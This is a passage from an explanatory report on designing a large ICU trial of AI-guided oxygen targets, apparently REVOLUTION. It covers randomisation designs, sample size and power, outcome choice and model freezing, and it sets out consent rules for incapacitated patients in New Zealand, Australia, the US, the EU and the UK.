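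Investigators can also randomise days. *Enhanced PeriOperative Care and Health protection programme* is the protocol of a Dutch trial on preventing wound infections that randomises days at each hospital, so everyone who has surgery there on a given day gets the same care. An operation fits into a day, but ICU patients stay longer, so the same staff would soon be looking after patients admitted on "model days" and "control days" in neighbouring beds.

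### The price of randomising whole ICUs

If a trial randomises whole ICUs, doctors in the control units never see the AI's recommendations, and contamination mostly disappears. But patients in the same ICU share staff, equipment and local habits, and come from the same area, so their outcomes are somewhat similar. Each extra patient from the same unit therefore adds less information than a patient from a new unit.

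The intracluster correlation, ρ, measures this likeness as the share of all variation in the outcome that comes from differences between ICUs. For ICUs with m patients each, the loss of information is:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Dividing the number of patients by the design effect gives the number of individually randomised patients who would provide the same information. With 50 ICUs, 480 patients in each, and a correlation of 0.001, the design effect is 1.48, so 24,000 patients provide as much information as about 16,200 randomised individually. Many investigators would accept that loss to avoid contamination.

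However, 0.001 is far too optimistic for 50 ICUs. Buell and colleagues reported it for PILOT, which took place in a single hospital, so it can't reflect differences between hospitals. *Sample size requirements and intra-cluster correlations for stepped wedge cluster randomised trials* (Hughes-Gooding, Baggio and colleagues, 2026) gives a much better estimate, based on registry records from 132 ICUs in Australia and New Zealand. Among patients who needed a ventilator after an unplanned admission to one of the Mega-ROX units, 23.0 per cent died in hospital within 90 days, and the intra-cluster correlation was 0.018.

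At that death rate, a correlation of 0.018 means that a typical ICU's mortality differs from the average by five or six percentage points, well above any plausible effect of an oxygen target. The design effect rises to 9.6, so 24,000 patients provide only as much information as about 2,500 independent patients, fewer than EXPRESS plans to enrol in one hospital. (The formula slightly overstates the loss, because patients admitted many months apart are less alike.) Enrolling more patients in the same 50 ICUs would barely help, because the equivalent number can never exceed 50 ÷ 0.018, or about 2,800.

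With a design effect of 9.6, randomising whole ICUs is worthwhile only if contamination would otherwise affect at least about two-thirds of the control group. With the PILOT figure, the threshold falls to 18 per cent. The choice between randomising patients and randomising ICUs therefore depends largely on a number that investigators can look up in a registry before the trial starts.

In a cluster trial, staff also know their unit's group before the patient arrives, which may influence whom they enrol. Hemming and Taljaard consider this risk more serious than contamination. If doctors in the AI units entered data only for patients they thought the model could help, the two groups would differ from the start, biasing the result in an unpredictable direction. Investigators can avoid this by including every eligible patient admitted to each ICU, whether or not anyone consulted the model.

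### ICUs that switch over time

Much of the loss comes from comparing one set of ICUs with another. If every ICU uses the model in some periods and not in others, the investigators can compare each ICU with itself, and lasting differences between hospitals cancel out.

In a cluster crossover trial, half the ICUs start with one treatment and half with the other, and later they swap. PEPTIC used this design to compare two types of drug for preventing stomach bleeding in 26,828 ventilated patients in 50 ICUs, according to the editorial *Proton Pump Inhibitors vs Histamine 2 Receptor Blockers for Stress Ulcer Prophylaxis* (2020). PILOT switched a single hospital between three oxygen targets over 18 two-month periods, according to Critical Care Reviews' *pilot trial*.

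The design effect for one swap is 1 + (m − 1)ρ − mη, where m is now the number of patients per ICU in each period and η is the correlation between patients in the same ICU but different periods. Hughes-Gooding and colleagues found that η was 88 per cent of ρ, which gives a design effect of about 1.5 when m is 240.

The required sample size is sensitive to that second correlation, η. In *Understanding the cluster randomised crossover design*, Arnup, McKenzie and colleagues (2017) calculated how many patients a trial would need to detect a fall in ICU mortality from 8.7 to 7.2 per cent, assuming 1,200 patients per ICU in each period. It would need 10,090 patients if they were randomised individually, 51,581 in a cluster crossover trial, and 134,792 if each ICU kept the same treatment throughout. The last design would require 113 ICUs, and Australia and New Zealand had 37 of the relevant type.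 Lowering η from 0.007 to 0.006 would add more than 12,000 patients to the crossover trial.

Crossover designs suit drugs and fixed targets, because staff can stop using a drug or target when the period ends. Doctors who have worked with a model for a year will still remember what they learned from it after the investigators turn it off. That knowledge would contaminate the control periods that follow, even with a gap between periods.

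A stepped-wedge trial avoids this because no unit ever gives up the model. All ICUs start with usual care and then adopt the model in a random order, a few at a time. Hughes-Gooding and colleagues give a worked example with 50 ICUs, with five switching every two months. Over 22 months, the trial would enrol about 24,750 patients and have an 81.6 per cent chance of detecting a fall in mortality of 2.7 percentage points.

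In this design, however, most patients with usual care come early and most patients with the model come late, so a bad flu winter or a general improvement in care can look like an effect of the model unless the analysis corrects for it. Hemming and Taljaard add that the analysis may assume the intervention has its full effect at once. Doctors may need months to learn when to trust a recommendation. Every ICU also ends up using the model before anyone knows whether it works.

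### How many patients

Investigators usually want an 80 or 90 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, which statisticians call power. For a trial that randomises individuals, the smallest difference in deaths it can detect with 80 per cent power is roughly:

2.8 × √(2 × p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the death rate and n the number of patients in each group. For 90 per cent power, 3.24 replaces 2.8. With 12,000 patients per group and an assumed death rate of 30 per cent, the detectable difference is about 1.7 percentage points with 80 per cent power and 1.9 with 90 per cent. Because n is under a square root, halving the detectable difference takes four times as many patients. Mega-ROX planned for 90 per cent power to detect a difference of 1.5 percentage points, and that alone required 38,420 patients.

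The next table applies the same reasoning to 24,000 patients in 50 ICUs, using the registry's 23 per cent death rate and its correlations. The stepped-wedge row uses the published example, which has a slightly larger total. The other cluster rows assume ICUs of equal size, so their figures are a little optimistic.

| What chance assigns | Equivalent number of individually randomised patients | Detectable difference in deaths, 80% power |
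|---|---|---|
| Each patient's group | 24,000 | 1.5 points |
| Which treatment each ICU uses first (crossover) | 16,000 | 1.9 points |
| When each ICU adopts the model (stepped wedge) | 8,000 | 2.7 points |
| Each ICU's group for the whole trial | 2,500 | 4.7 points |

By this calculation, a stepped wedge is more powerful than randomising individuals only if contamination affects more than 40 per cent of control patients. The reasons for choosing a stepped wedge therefore have to be mainly practical, for example that staff find it easier to run one system for the whole unit.

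### When the advice changes little

These calculations use the average difference across everyone in the trial, but advice can only help patients whose treatment it changes. Suppose doctors would have chosen the recommended target anyway for 60 per cent of patients, and that following the model saves three lives per hundred among the other 40 per cent. The death rate across the whole trial then falls by 1.2 percentage points. With 12,000 patients per group and a 30 per cent death rate, an individually randomised trial would have a 53 per cent chance of detecting that difference. The stepped-wedge trial in the worked example would have about a 25 per cent chance. Raising the power to 80 per cent would take about 45,000 individually randomised patients in total, more than Mega-ROX enrolled.

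If doctors also rejected a fifth of the recommendations that differed from their own plans, the average gain would fall below one point. In PEPTIC, a large trial, doctors were free to depart from the assigned treatment by switching any patient to the other type of drug. Hospital mortality was 18.3 per cent in one group and 17.5 per cent in the other, which was not a statistically significant difference, and the investigators warned that the switches might limit what anyone could conclude.

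To limit poor adherence, Mega-ROX staff planned to check at least one patient in 40 directly, and ICUs that often departed from the assigned oxygen level could lose the right to enrol patients. In a trial of AI advice, removing ICUs that often didn't follow the advice would distort the result, because the model's effect on survival depends partly on whether doctors follow it.

### Randomising only where the model and the doctor disagree

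Investigators could leave out patients whose treatment would be the same either way, because they add only noise to the comparison. The doctor would record an intended target, a computer would compare it with the model's recommendation, and only patients for whom the two differed would enter the trial. In the example above, the trial would need about 7,100 such patients for 80 per cent power, and investigators would have to screen about 17,800 to find them.

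With only two possible targets, however, enrolment reveals the model's recommendation. A doctor who has chosen the lower target and learns that the patient is in the trial knows that the model recommends the higher one, even if the patient is in the control group. Some doctors would then change their minds, and others would object to having a decision they had just made overruled at random.

A better version randomises all patients but still records the doctor's intended target. The model runs silently for control patients, and the main analysis compares deaths only among patients for whom the model and the doctor disagreed. No staff learn which control patients are in this group. In the same example, a trial of 24,000 patients would have about a 90 per cent chance of detecting the effect, instead of 53 per cent. Multiplying the measured effect by 0.4, the share of patients for whom the model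 and the doctor disagreed, would give the average gain across all patients.

This adds a question for each patient at a busy moment, and it alters the control group slightly, because doctors who have to name a target may think harder about it. A doctor's first intention also may not match what the patient gets six hours later. Most importantly, doctors have to answer before they know the patient's group. If they know they are about to get advice, they may enter the first number that comes to mind, and the two groups' intentions would no longer be comparable. Doctors always know the group when investigators randomise whole ICUs, so this analysis works properly only in trials that randomise individual patients.

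### Choosing the outcome

Death is the obvious primary outcome for a model designed to prevent it, because it matters to everyone and staff who know a patient's group can't record it differently. Investigators still need to choose carefully which deaths to count and over what period. Mega-ROX counted deaths in hospital up to 90 days and treated everyone discharged before then as alive, which makes the data easy to collect but misses patients who die soon after going home. UK-ROX counted all deaths within 90 days, wherever they occurred. The period should also match the one used to train the model. The 2024 oxygen model predicted deaths within 28 days, and the oxygen target that is best for surviving a month may not be best for surviving six.

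Ventilator-free days vary more between patients than a yes-or-no outcome does, so a smaller trial can detect a benefit. But they combine death with speed of recovery, which can hide harm. If 30 per cent of one group die and the survivors average 18 ventilator-free days, while 32 per cent of another group die and the survivors average 19, the group averages are 12.6 and 12.9, counting each death as zero days. The second group looks better despite two more deaths per hundred patients.

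Staff also decide when a patient comes off the ventilator. A patient with a low oxygen target needs less oxygen to reach it, so may look ready sooner. Ventilator-free days are therefore a poor outcome measure for a trial of oxygen advice. *TARGET Protein*, the analysis plan of a nutrition trial in eight ICUs, instead counts the days a patient is alive and out of hospital up to day 90. That measure covers more of the recovery but still combines recovery and death in one number.

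Counts of deaths and days don't measure whether survivors can think clearly, walk or live at home. This matters most after a brain injury, when too little oxygen might leave a patient alive but disabled. LOGICAL assessed survivors' recovery at six months, but it had fewer than 2,000 patients. Contacting every survivor in a trial of 24,000 would cost far more, but the trial could follow a random sample instead. If it sampled 1,000 patients from each group and about half had a good outcome, it could detect a difference of about six percentage points, which is enough to rule out a large harm.

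### Registries and platform trials

Large ICU trials keep their costs down by taking outcomes from registries to which hospitals already send data. Mega-ROX planned to identify its patients in national ICU registries to avoid collecting their outcomes separately. In McMillan (2025), *‘Landmark’ RCT study clarifies the safety of administering lower levels of oxygen*, a leader of UK-ROX says routinely collected data made a trial of that size feasible. REVOLUTION will probably have to work the same way, because its New Zealand grant comes to about NZ$700 for each of the 7,000 patients expected there and must also pay for refining the model.

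The main registry for Australia and New Zealand covers 98 per cent of Australian ICUs and 67 per cent of New Zealand's, according to Hughes-Gooding and colleagues. It can supply data on deaths but presumably not the details specific to an AI trial. Staff or software would have to add the AI's recommendation, the time it appeared, the model version, the target the doctor chose, and some measure of the patient's actual oxygen saturation.

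A platform trial keeps one organisation running while treatments are added and dropped. The Danish-led Intensive Care Platform Trial (INCEPT) has a planned enrolment of 10,000 patients at 21 sites, according to Decentrialz's *The Intensive Care Platform Trial*. It groups related treatments into "domains", each of which works like a separate trial, and one patient can take part in several. Treatments are dropped according to preset rules, as TrialX's *The Intensive Care Platform Trial* explains. One domain could compare a treatment rule for oxygen with usual care and with a single fixed target.

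INCEPT may also use response-adaptive randomisation, in which the odds of getting a treatment rise as evidence in its favour builds up. The plan for Mega-ROX included this too. More patients may get the better treatment during the trial, but the groups become unequal, which reduces precision somewhat, and their makeup shifts over time. Adaptive randomisation also makes it harder to train the oxygen model on Mega-ROX data, because the chance of getting the lower oxygen target may have varied with the patient's diagnosis and date of enrolment. An analyst who assumed even odds throughout could mistake a change in the odds for an effect of oxygen.

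### Freezing the model

Developers can change software during a trial, whereas a drug stays the same. The simplest policy is to freeze the model before the first patient enrols, so that the result applies to one identifiable product. That means fixing the algorithm, its inputs, the thresholds that turn predictions into recommendations, and the wording on the screen, since a change to any of these can change what doctors do.

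During a trial that lasts several years, hospitals change their sensors and practices, and new results come out from other trials. If the investigators freeze the model, they may end up having tested one that nobody wants to use any more. But if they improve it repeatedly, the final result is an average over several versions, and the benefit of a good early version could hide the harm done by a bad later one.

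Retraining on the trial's own patients is the riskiest kind of update. Someone would have to see outcomes by group during the trial, which normally only an independent committee may do. Treatment in the AI group would also depend on the old model's recommendations, so the new model would be trained partly on data that the old one had influenced.

If the software has a fault, such as reading a laboratory result in the wrong unit, the developers have to correct it, record the date, and analyse patients treated before and after the correction both separately and together. For improvements, the investigators could run the new version silently alongside the old one and see how often the two disagree. If the new version seems worth testing, they can add it as another group and randomise patients between the old model, the new model and usual care over the same months.

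A stepped wedge leaves little room for introducing a new version of the model during the trial. In the worked example, the 50 ICUs provide usual care in half of their two-month periods. If the investigators introduced a new version at the start of the seventh period, the ICUs would provide usual care in only a fifth of the remaining periods, and none would provide it in the last two months. The investigators would have too few control patients to tell an improvement in the model from an improvement in ICU care generally.

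### What REVOLUTION has disclosed

| Choice | Published | Undisclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | Doctors choose the oxygen level without AI | Whether they follow any protocol |
| Unit of randomisation | None | Patient, clinician or ICU, and whether ICUs switch |
| Size | More than 24,000 patients in 50 ICUs | Assumed death rate, target effect and power |
| Outcome | Survival | When deaths count, and any measure of function |
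| Data and adaptation | None | Use of registries, and any adaptive features |
| Model | Refined on Mega-ROX data before the trial | Whether it stays frozen during the trial |

A stepped wedge, which would randomise ICUs rather than individual patients, seems the most likely design for REVOLUTION. Hughes-Gooding and colleagues explain that they analysed the Mega-ROX ICUs separately because they were planning a stepped-wedge trial of oxygen targets. Two of them, Paul Young and the statistician Jessica Kasza, are named researchers on the REVOLUTION grant, according to the Health Research Council of New Zealand. The paper's worked example has 50 ICUs and 24,750 patients, almost exactly the numbers announced for REVOLUTION four months later. However, the planned trial is not named in the paper, and the team may have changed its plans since.

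If so, REVOLUTION has less statistical power than its size suggests. The ICU-ROX counts point to a gain of about two lives per hundred patients over giving everyone the higher target. Even if doctors followed every recommendation, a stepped wedge trial of this size would have only about a 56 per cent chance of detecting that gain, compared with more than 90 per cent if the same number of patients were individually randomised. The investigators should explain in the protocol what advantage they expect from the stepped wedge in exchange for the lower power.

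## Enrolling patients who cannot consent

In a stepped-wedge trial, every patient admitted after an ICU switches over gets AI-guided treatment, so patients and families have no individual assignment to accept or refuse. If investigators randomise individual patients instead, they could ask each one to consent, but almost none are awake to answer. Both designs therefore need a lawful way to enrol patients without ordinary consent. The rules for doing so also determine whose deaths investigators may include in the analysis, and refusals by families can make the groups differ for reasons other than the treatment.

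### Why ordinary consent fails

At Wellington ICU, where Paul Young works, a researcher normally explains the study in full and gives the patient an information sheet. The patient may discuss it with family or whānau (Māori for extended family) before signing a form. This process requires the patient to be awake and have time to think.

Trials of life support often have to start within hours. ACTiVE, a trial of a self-adjusting ventilator in the Netherlands and Switzerland, enrolled only adults who had been on a ventilator in the ICU for less than an hour, according to The Bottom Line's *ACTiVE*, a summary on a trial-review site. UK-ROX allowed 12 hours, and Martin and colleagues report that staff typically randomised patients five hours after ventilation in the ICU began. If staff had to find a relative first, the trial would lose patients who live alone, whose families are abroad, or who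 die before anyone arrives. The remaining patients would spend their first hours, often the most dangerous, on whatever treatment the doctor chose.

Relatives who do arrive in time may have just heard that a parent or partner could die. Some will sign any form a doctor gives them, and others will refuse because they are too overwhelmed to consider a trial. Neither answer is strong evidence of what the patient would have wanted.

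Excluding everyone who can't consent would leave these patients worse off as a group. *Informed consent*, part of the research standards of New Zealand's National Ethics Advisory Committee (NEAC), warns that ICU care may then rest on weaker evidence. The standards allow research with people who can't consent only if a study of consenting patients could not properly answer the question.

### Four alternatives

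With substitute consent, someone other than the patient decides before enrolment whether the patient will take part. In Denmark, the BOX trial of blood-pressure and oxygen targets after cardiac arrest got consent from the next of kin and from a doctor independent of the trial, according to *A randomized, double-blind trial comparing the effect of two blood pressure targets*. Patients who recovered enough to decide were then asked for their own consent. This approach protects patients well when a relative is at the bedside, but not when they arrive alone.

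With deferred consent, staff enrol the patient first and ask permission afterwards. The name is a little misleading, since nobody can agree to treatment that has already happened. The patient or family can still decide whether the patient stays in the trial and whether the investigators may use the data. Oxy-PICU (2019), a British trial of oxygen targets in children, told parents in its information sheet that their child had already received oxygen as part of the study, and asked only for consent to include the child's information.

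Several countries have an exception for emergency research, which lets investigators enrol a patient without anyone's prior agreement when the condition is life-threatening and the treatment can't wait. The investigators usually have to show that the patient stands to benefit, and to contact the family as soon as they can.

An ethics committee can grant a waiver, which means researchers don't have to ask for consent at all, when the research adds very little risk and would be impracticable if consent were required. ICU-RESUS, an American trial that trained staff to resuscitate children better, got a waiver partly because it changed the staff's training rather than any individual child's treatment. *Improving outcomes after pediatric cardiac arrest* explains that the trial also had to include every eligible resuscitation to be valid.

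### New Zealand's best-interests test

New Zealand, where REVOLUTION will recruit around 7,000 patients, has an unusually strict rule for patients who can't consent when nobody entitled to consent for them is available. Under Right 7(4) of the Health and Disability Commissioner's *Code of Health and Disability Services Consumers' Rights*, which has the force of law, staff may provide a service only if it is in the patient's best interests and they have taken reasonable steps to find out the patient's views. If they learn those views, they must have reasonable grounds to believe the patient would have chosen the service. If they don't learn them, they must take into account the views of available people who care about the patient's welfare.

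Those people advise but do not consent. Relatives have no automatic right to decide for another adult, according to the Health and Disability Commissioner's *Informed consent for consumers who are not competent*. A court-appointed welfare guardian can decide for the patient, and so can someone who holds the patient's enduring power of attorney. But NEAC points out that neither may agree to a "medical experiment" unless its purpose is to save the patient's life or prevent serious damage to their health. New Zealand's courts have never considered what counts as a medical experiment.

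NEAC interprets best interests as a net benefit, so taking part must be better for the patient than not taking part. Extra monitoring of the patient counts as a benefit, but benefits to future patients don't. Taken literally, this standard is hard to reconcile with randomly assigning patients to one of two ordinary treatments. A doctor who believes one treatment is better for a patient should use it, and without a preference the doctor has no obvious reason to think the patient gains by joining the trial.

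Mega-ROX handled the problem through its exclusions. The best-interests rule excluded patients for whom a doctor thought either oxygen regimen was indicated or contraindicated, and patients whose death was imminent and inevitable (Young, Al-Fares and colleagues, 2024, *Protocol and statistical analysis plan for the mega randomised registry trial*). In countries without a best-interests test, the trial replaced this criterion with one about whether either regimen was indicated or contraindicated, according to ANZCTR. So the New Zealand test seems to have excluded much the same patients as ordinary clinical judgement did elsewhere.

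The trial's public summary on ANZCTR gave another argument: every patient "benefits from the information gained from previous patients", because the odds of assignment could shift towards the better regimen. But this benefit was tiny. In the cardiac arrest part of Mega-ROX, the odds could reach at most 1.05 to 1, which raises a patient's chance of getting the favoured regimen from 50 to 51.2 per cent. If that regimen saved 1.5 more lives per hundred patients than the other, the shift would save about one life per 5,500 patients.

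AI advice fits the test better, because patients can't get it outside the trial. A doctor with good reason to expect the advice to help can say that enrolment gives the patient a chance of getting it, and that a patient in the control group loses nothing. But the uncertain evidence from ICU-ROX makes good reason hard to establish, and a doctor who doubts that evidence could not honestly enrol anyone.

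The Health and Disability Commissioner has concluded that best interests "is not the right test for research". The Commissioner proposed allowing research with adults who can't consent only if it poses no more than minimal risk and burden to them, with added protections such as compulsory ethical review. But the Commissioner's *Executive Summary* (2025) on the latest review of the Code does not list that change among its recommendations. It advises finalising changes only when the direction of related reforms is clear. REVOLUTION should plan for the current best-interests test to apply in 2028.

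### Rules in other countries

Australia's national guideline for ethics committees is the National Statement on Ethical Conduct in Human Research. *Design of the RINSE Trial*, the 2011 protocol of an ambulance trial in cardiac arrest, quotes the conditions then in force. In addition to the conditions for waiving consent, the Statement required that emergency research offer a reasonable possibility of benefit over standard care and that staff inform the patient or relatives as soon as reasonably possible. The Statement has since been revised, so investigators planning a new trial need to check the current wording.

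State law also applies. In New South Wales, a tribunal must approve a clinical trial before adults who lack capacity can join, and it can then allow a "person responsible", often a spouse or relative, to consent for each patient. In Victoria, the patient's medical treatment decision maker consents, and a separate procedure involving the state's Public Advocate covers patients without one. REVOLUTION's 38 Australian ICUs may therefore need several enrolment procedures for the same oxygen advice.

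In the United States, the Common Rule covers most federally funded studies, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has its own regulations for trials of drugs and devices. The FDA regulations had no general waiver of consent for minimal-risk trials until section 50.22 took effect in January 2024.

| Rule | Main conditions | Could it cover an AI-guided oxygen target? |
|---|---|---|
| Australia: waiver under the National Statement (2011 wording) | No more than low risk; benefits justify not asking; consent impracticable; no likely reason to think patients would refuse | Plausibly, if both targets are in ordinary use and state law allows it |
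| US: 21 CFR 50.24, emergency research | Life-threatening condition; existing treatments unproven or unsatisfactory; prospect of direct benefit; no time to reach a representative; consultation with the local community and public notice | Probably not, because staff can often reach relatives before the choice of target becomes urgent |
| US: 21 CFR 50.22, minimal risk | No more than minimal risk; impracticable without a waiver; no adverse effect on rights and welfare; information afterwards where appropriate | Plausibly, for non-binding advice limited to accepted targets |
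| EU: Article 35 of the drug-trial regulation and Article 68 of the device regulation | Sudden serious condition; expected direct benefit; no time to ask a representative; no known objection; minimal risk compared with standard treatment; consent sought without undue delay | Possibly, if enrolment has to happen within hours |
| England and Wales: Mental Capacity Act 2005 | Research connected with the patient's condition; possible benefit without disproportionate burden, or negligible risk; an approved procedure for urgent enrolment | Yes, with UK-ROX as a close precedent |

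Trials of medicines in the UK are governed by separate regulations, not the Mental Capacity Act, and these have their own emergency provision. UK-ROX did not fall under them because it ran as a study without an investigational medicine. A European trial might have to satisfy the EU regulations for both medicine trials and medical devices, since medical oxygen is a medicine and software that gives treatment advice is usually a medical device.

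The closest precedent for REVOLUTION's probable design is SAVE-O2, an American stepped-wedge trial that encouraged hospitals to adopt an oxygen target for trauma patients. *A multicenter cluster randomized, stepped wedge implementation trial for targeted normoxia* explains that the trial's ethics board waived consent because the treating doctor could always depart from the target and the investigators collected data at the level of the hospital unit. Most of this reasoning applies to an advisory system, but it doesn't suit a closed-loop device that changes the oxygen by itself.

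Investigators need high adherence to detect an effect, but the argument for waiving consent relies on doctors' freedom to ignore the model. That argument gets weaker as investigators push doctors to follow the advice. An ethics committee could reasonably ask how often staff rejected the advice in the pilot, and whether anyone questioned them for doing so.

### How UK-ROX and Mega-ROX enrolled patients

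*Evaluating the clinical and cost-effectiveness of a conservative approach to oxygen therapy* (Martin, Shahid and colleagues, 2024) describes how UK-ROX used what British researchers call research without prior consent. Staff randomised an eligible patient as soon as possible. Once the emergency had passed, they asked a "personal consultee", usually someone close to the patient, what the patient would have wanted. If there was no such person, they could ask a nominated consultee. If the patient recovered, staff asked for the patient's own consent, and that decision overrode the consultee's.

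If a patient or consultee said no, the trial kept the data collected up to that point unless they asked otherwise. It also had approval to record the primary outcome, whether patients were alive at 90 days, for everyone except the 66 of 16,500 who had asked for all their data to be removed.

Mega-ROX's consent procedure varied by country. At the Dr Ziauddin Group of Hospitals in Pakistan, a relative could sign Ziauddin University's *Informed Consent Form* (2025) after a chance to ask questions. A separate *Withdrawal of Participation Form* (2025) let families withdraw in stages, for example by refusing the telephone call at day 90. In Ireland, the Health Research Consent Declaration Committee approved the trial, according to ANZCTR. The committee can allow researchers to use health data without explicit consent when the public interest in the research clearly outweighs the need for that consent.

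These differences matter for the oxygen model as well as for patients' rights. Where hospitals needed a relative's signature, people without family nearby will be rarer in the data than in the ICU. If REVOLUTION's team refines its model on those records, it could check whether the predictions are equally accurate in countries with different consent procedures.

### SUPPORT and the claim of no added risk

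The usual justification for enrolling patients without consent is that both treatments are already in ordinary use. The public summary of Mega-ROX, an oxygen trial, on ANZCTR states that "both approaches are safe". The hardest test of this argument was another oxygen trial, in babies born three to four months early.

SUPPORT randomised 1,316 infants in the United States to an oxygen saturation target of 85 to 89 per cent or 91 to 95 per cent. Many neonatal units at the time accepted anything from 85 to 95. The main worry was retinopathy, an eye disease that too much oxygen can cause and that can lead to blindness. In the results, published in 2010, 8.6 per cent of surviving infants with the lower target had severe retinopathy, compared with 17.9 per cent of those with the higher one. But 19.9 per cent of infants with the lower target died before leaving hospital, compared with 16.2 per cent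 of those with the higher target.

Parents had consented, so the dispute was about what they had been told. In March 2013 the Office for Human Research Protections, the US regulator for federally funded research, wrote to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, the lead site. The office said the consent forms had not adequately described the reasonably foreseeable risks of blindness, neurological damage and death.

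Leaders of the National Institutes of Health and many bioethicists defended the trial. They argued that both targets were accepted practice and that nobody had known the lower one would lead to more deaths. They also pointed out that infants in the trial had survived at least as often as similar infants outside it. Critics replied to the argument about accepted practice that a unit that accepts oxygen saturations of 85 to 95 per cent doesn't keep a baby between 85 and 89. Some defenders have gone further and suggested that SUPPORT should have qualified for a waiver of consent. In June 2013, the regulator suspended its action against the university while it worked on guidance.

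The comparison with infants outside the trial is weak, because parents who can be approached before a very early birth have usually had more warning and more care beforehand. The argument from accepted practice is better, but it is about average risk, and parents care about the risk to their own child, which the trial changed. Suppose half of the infants would have had the lower target anyway and half the higher one. Randomising them all leaves the overall number of deaths unchanged. But an infant whose doctor would have chosen the higher target now has an even chance of getting the lower one, and on SUPPORT's figures that chance raises the infant's risk of death by nearly two percentage points. The risk falls by the same amount for an infant who would otherwise have had the lower target.

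Draft guidance from the regulator in October 2014 took roughly this view. Under the draft, if a study aims to compare the risks of accepted treatments, and taking part changes which treatment some people get, researchers should disclose those risks as risks of the research. The guidance appears never to have been finalized. It also doesn't settle when a committee may waive consent, since a risk can be worth disclosing and still be minimal.

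For AI-guided oxygen, the "no added risk" argument conflicts with the reason for doing the trial, which is that the wrong oxygen target may kill some patients. Investigators can't give a funder that reason and then tell an ethics committee that the choice of target hardly matters.

Enrolling patients without asking anyone is easier to justify if doctors choose the target in both groups. Control patients then get the care they would have had anyway, and the trial adds risk only where the model's advice leads a doctor to make a worse choice. Limiting the model to accepted targets keeps that risk down. This justification doesn't apply to a trial that assigns targets at random while the model runs without showing doctors its recommendations, and the case for enrolling patients in such a trial without asking anyone weakens as the evidence for the model grows.

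### Patients who disappear after randomisation

Deferred consent weakens a trial's evidence if investigators may use only the data of patients for whom someone later consents. ACTiVE, which found no difference in ventilator-free days, required written consent within 72 hours. According to The Bottom Line, the trial randomised 1,514 patients and excluded 313 because it did not obtain that consent (150 of 752 in the closed-loop group and 163 of 762 in the control group).

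The site lists this as a weakness but notes that the exclusions were balanced between the groups and that clinicians did not choose them. Balanced numbers are only mildly reassuring, because the groups could still be missing different kinds of patients. In a hypothetical trial of 1,500 patients, the treatment has no effect and 300 patients die in each group. Patients are then excluded as follows.

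| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised | 750 | 750 |
| Deaths excluded | 75 of 300 (25%) | 54 of 300 (18%) |
| Survivors excluded | 81 of 450 (18%) | 99 of 450 (22%) |
| All exclusions | 156 (20.8%) | 153 (20.4%) |
| Deaths among patients analysed | 225 of 594 (37.9%) | 246 of 597 (41.2%) |

The AI group appears to have 3.3 fewer deaths per hundred patients. A larger trial would make this false result statistically significant without removing the bias. The 3.3-point difference is also more than REVOLUTION could detect as a real effect under most designs. Similar ages and diagnoses in the two groups would not rule out the bias, because it comes from what happened after enrolment.

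This pattern is quite plausible in a trial of AI. A bereaved family that learns a computer advised on their relative's oxygen may be more likely to refuse consent than one whose relative had ordinary care. Each such refusal removes a death from the AI group, so greater distrust of AI among families would make the AI look safer.

UK-ROX shows how much a different rule helps. It removed 28 patients from the low-target group and 38 from the usual-care group. Even if all the patients removed from one group had died and all those removed from the other had survived, the difference in deaths would have stayed between 0.1 and 0.9 percentage points, compared with the 0.5 observed. The same extreme assumptions in ACTiVE would move the difference in 28-day deaths by about 20 points in either direction. The real bias in ACTiVE was probably far smaller, but its size can't be determined from the trial's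 data.

Mega-ROX may partly share this problem, because Young and colleagues planned to exclude everyone whose consent for the use of data was withdrawn or never given. When the main results appear, readers should check how many patients were excluded for this reason, by group and by country.

For an AI trial, the simplest protection is to ask the ethics committee beforehand for permission to keep two facts about every patient: the assigned group and whether the patient was alive at the end of follow-up. A reasonable objection is that a family that refuses may want all of the patient's data removed. The UK-ROX compromise seems fair, because it keeps those facts when nobody answers but deletes them when someone explicitly asks. ACTiVE, by contrast, counted a family's failure to reply as a refusal.

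### Telling families about the model

Leaving the AI out of the information sheet would hide the purpose of a trial that tests AI advice. An AI recommendation between two ordinary oxygen targets could seem similar to the risk scores and calculators that doctors use every day without telling patients, and NEAC warns against overloading information sheets and wants the amount of detail to match the risk. But NEAC also requires researchers to give people whatever information a reasonable person in their circumstances would need in order to decide.

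The law is also starting to require disclosure in ordinary care. Under a Texas act in force since January 2026, health care providers have to tell patients or their representatives when they use AI in treatment. In an emergency, they can tell them later, as soon as reasonably possible.

Surveys suggest that most people want to know when AI is used in their health care. In a Pew Research Center survey of American adults published in 2023, 60 per cent said they would be uncomfortable if their own health care provider relied on AI. Platt, Nong and colleagues (2024), in *Public Attitudes Toward Notification of Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, found that more than 60 per cent of American adults strongly wanted to be notified of its use. Both surveys asked the general public about AI in general, so they don't show how the daughter of a ventilated patient would feel about an AI recommendation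 that a doctor had checked. A pilot in a few ICUs could ask families and recovered patients.

A short explanation could tell the family that a computer program suggested one of two oxygen ranges that the hospital already uses, that a doctor made the final decision, and that nobody yet knows whether the suggestions help. Families in both groups should get the same sheet. Oxy-PICU's sheet described both oxygen ranges and told parents that their child had been given one or the other. An AI trial could do the same, so that knowing the group has less influence on who refuses. Staff would still have to answer honestly if a family asked which group the patient was in.

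The hardest case is deciding whether to tell bereaved families that their relative was in a trial. *Protocol for a cluster randomised controlled feasibility study* describes a British trial of electric shocks for cardiac arrest. The researchers wanted to spare relatives unnecessary distress, but recognised that openness might prevent more upset later. The second concern seems stronger for AI, because a family that first learns from a journalist that software advised on a dead parent's oxygen may suspect that the hospital hid it.

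### Refusing the advice but keeping the care

Patients can refuse an advisory system and keep the rest of their treatment, including the ventilator and nursing. The doctor then sets the oxygen target without the system. Under NEAC's standards, withdrawing must not disadvantage the patient, and researchers should respect a refusal that an incapacitated patient expresses in words or by gesture.

A trial that randomises whole ICUs needs a procedure for refusals, because the system is on for everyone. Staff could mark the patient's record so that nobody enters the data into the model. Staff who have already seen the recommendation can't forget it, but a doctor can reassess the target and stop consulting the model. If the family allows it, the investigators should still count the patient in the original group, because removing everyone who refuses would bring back the bias that exclusions cause.

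Refusing a closed-loop device means switching to manual control. An ICU can do that only if it has enough staff to adjust the oxygen by hand, so a hospital that cut staff because of the device could no longer offer a real choice.

### Who consents to reuse of the data

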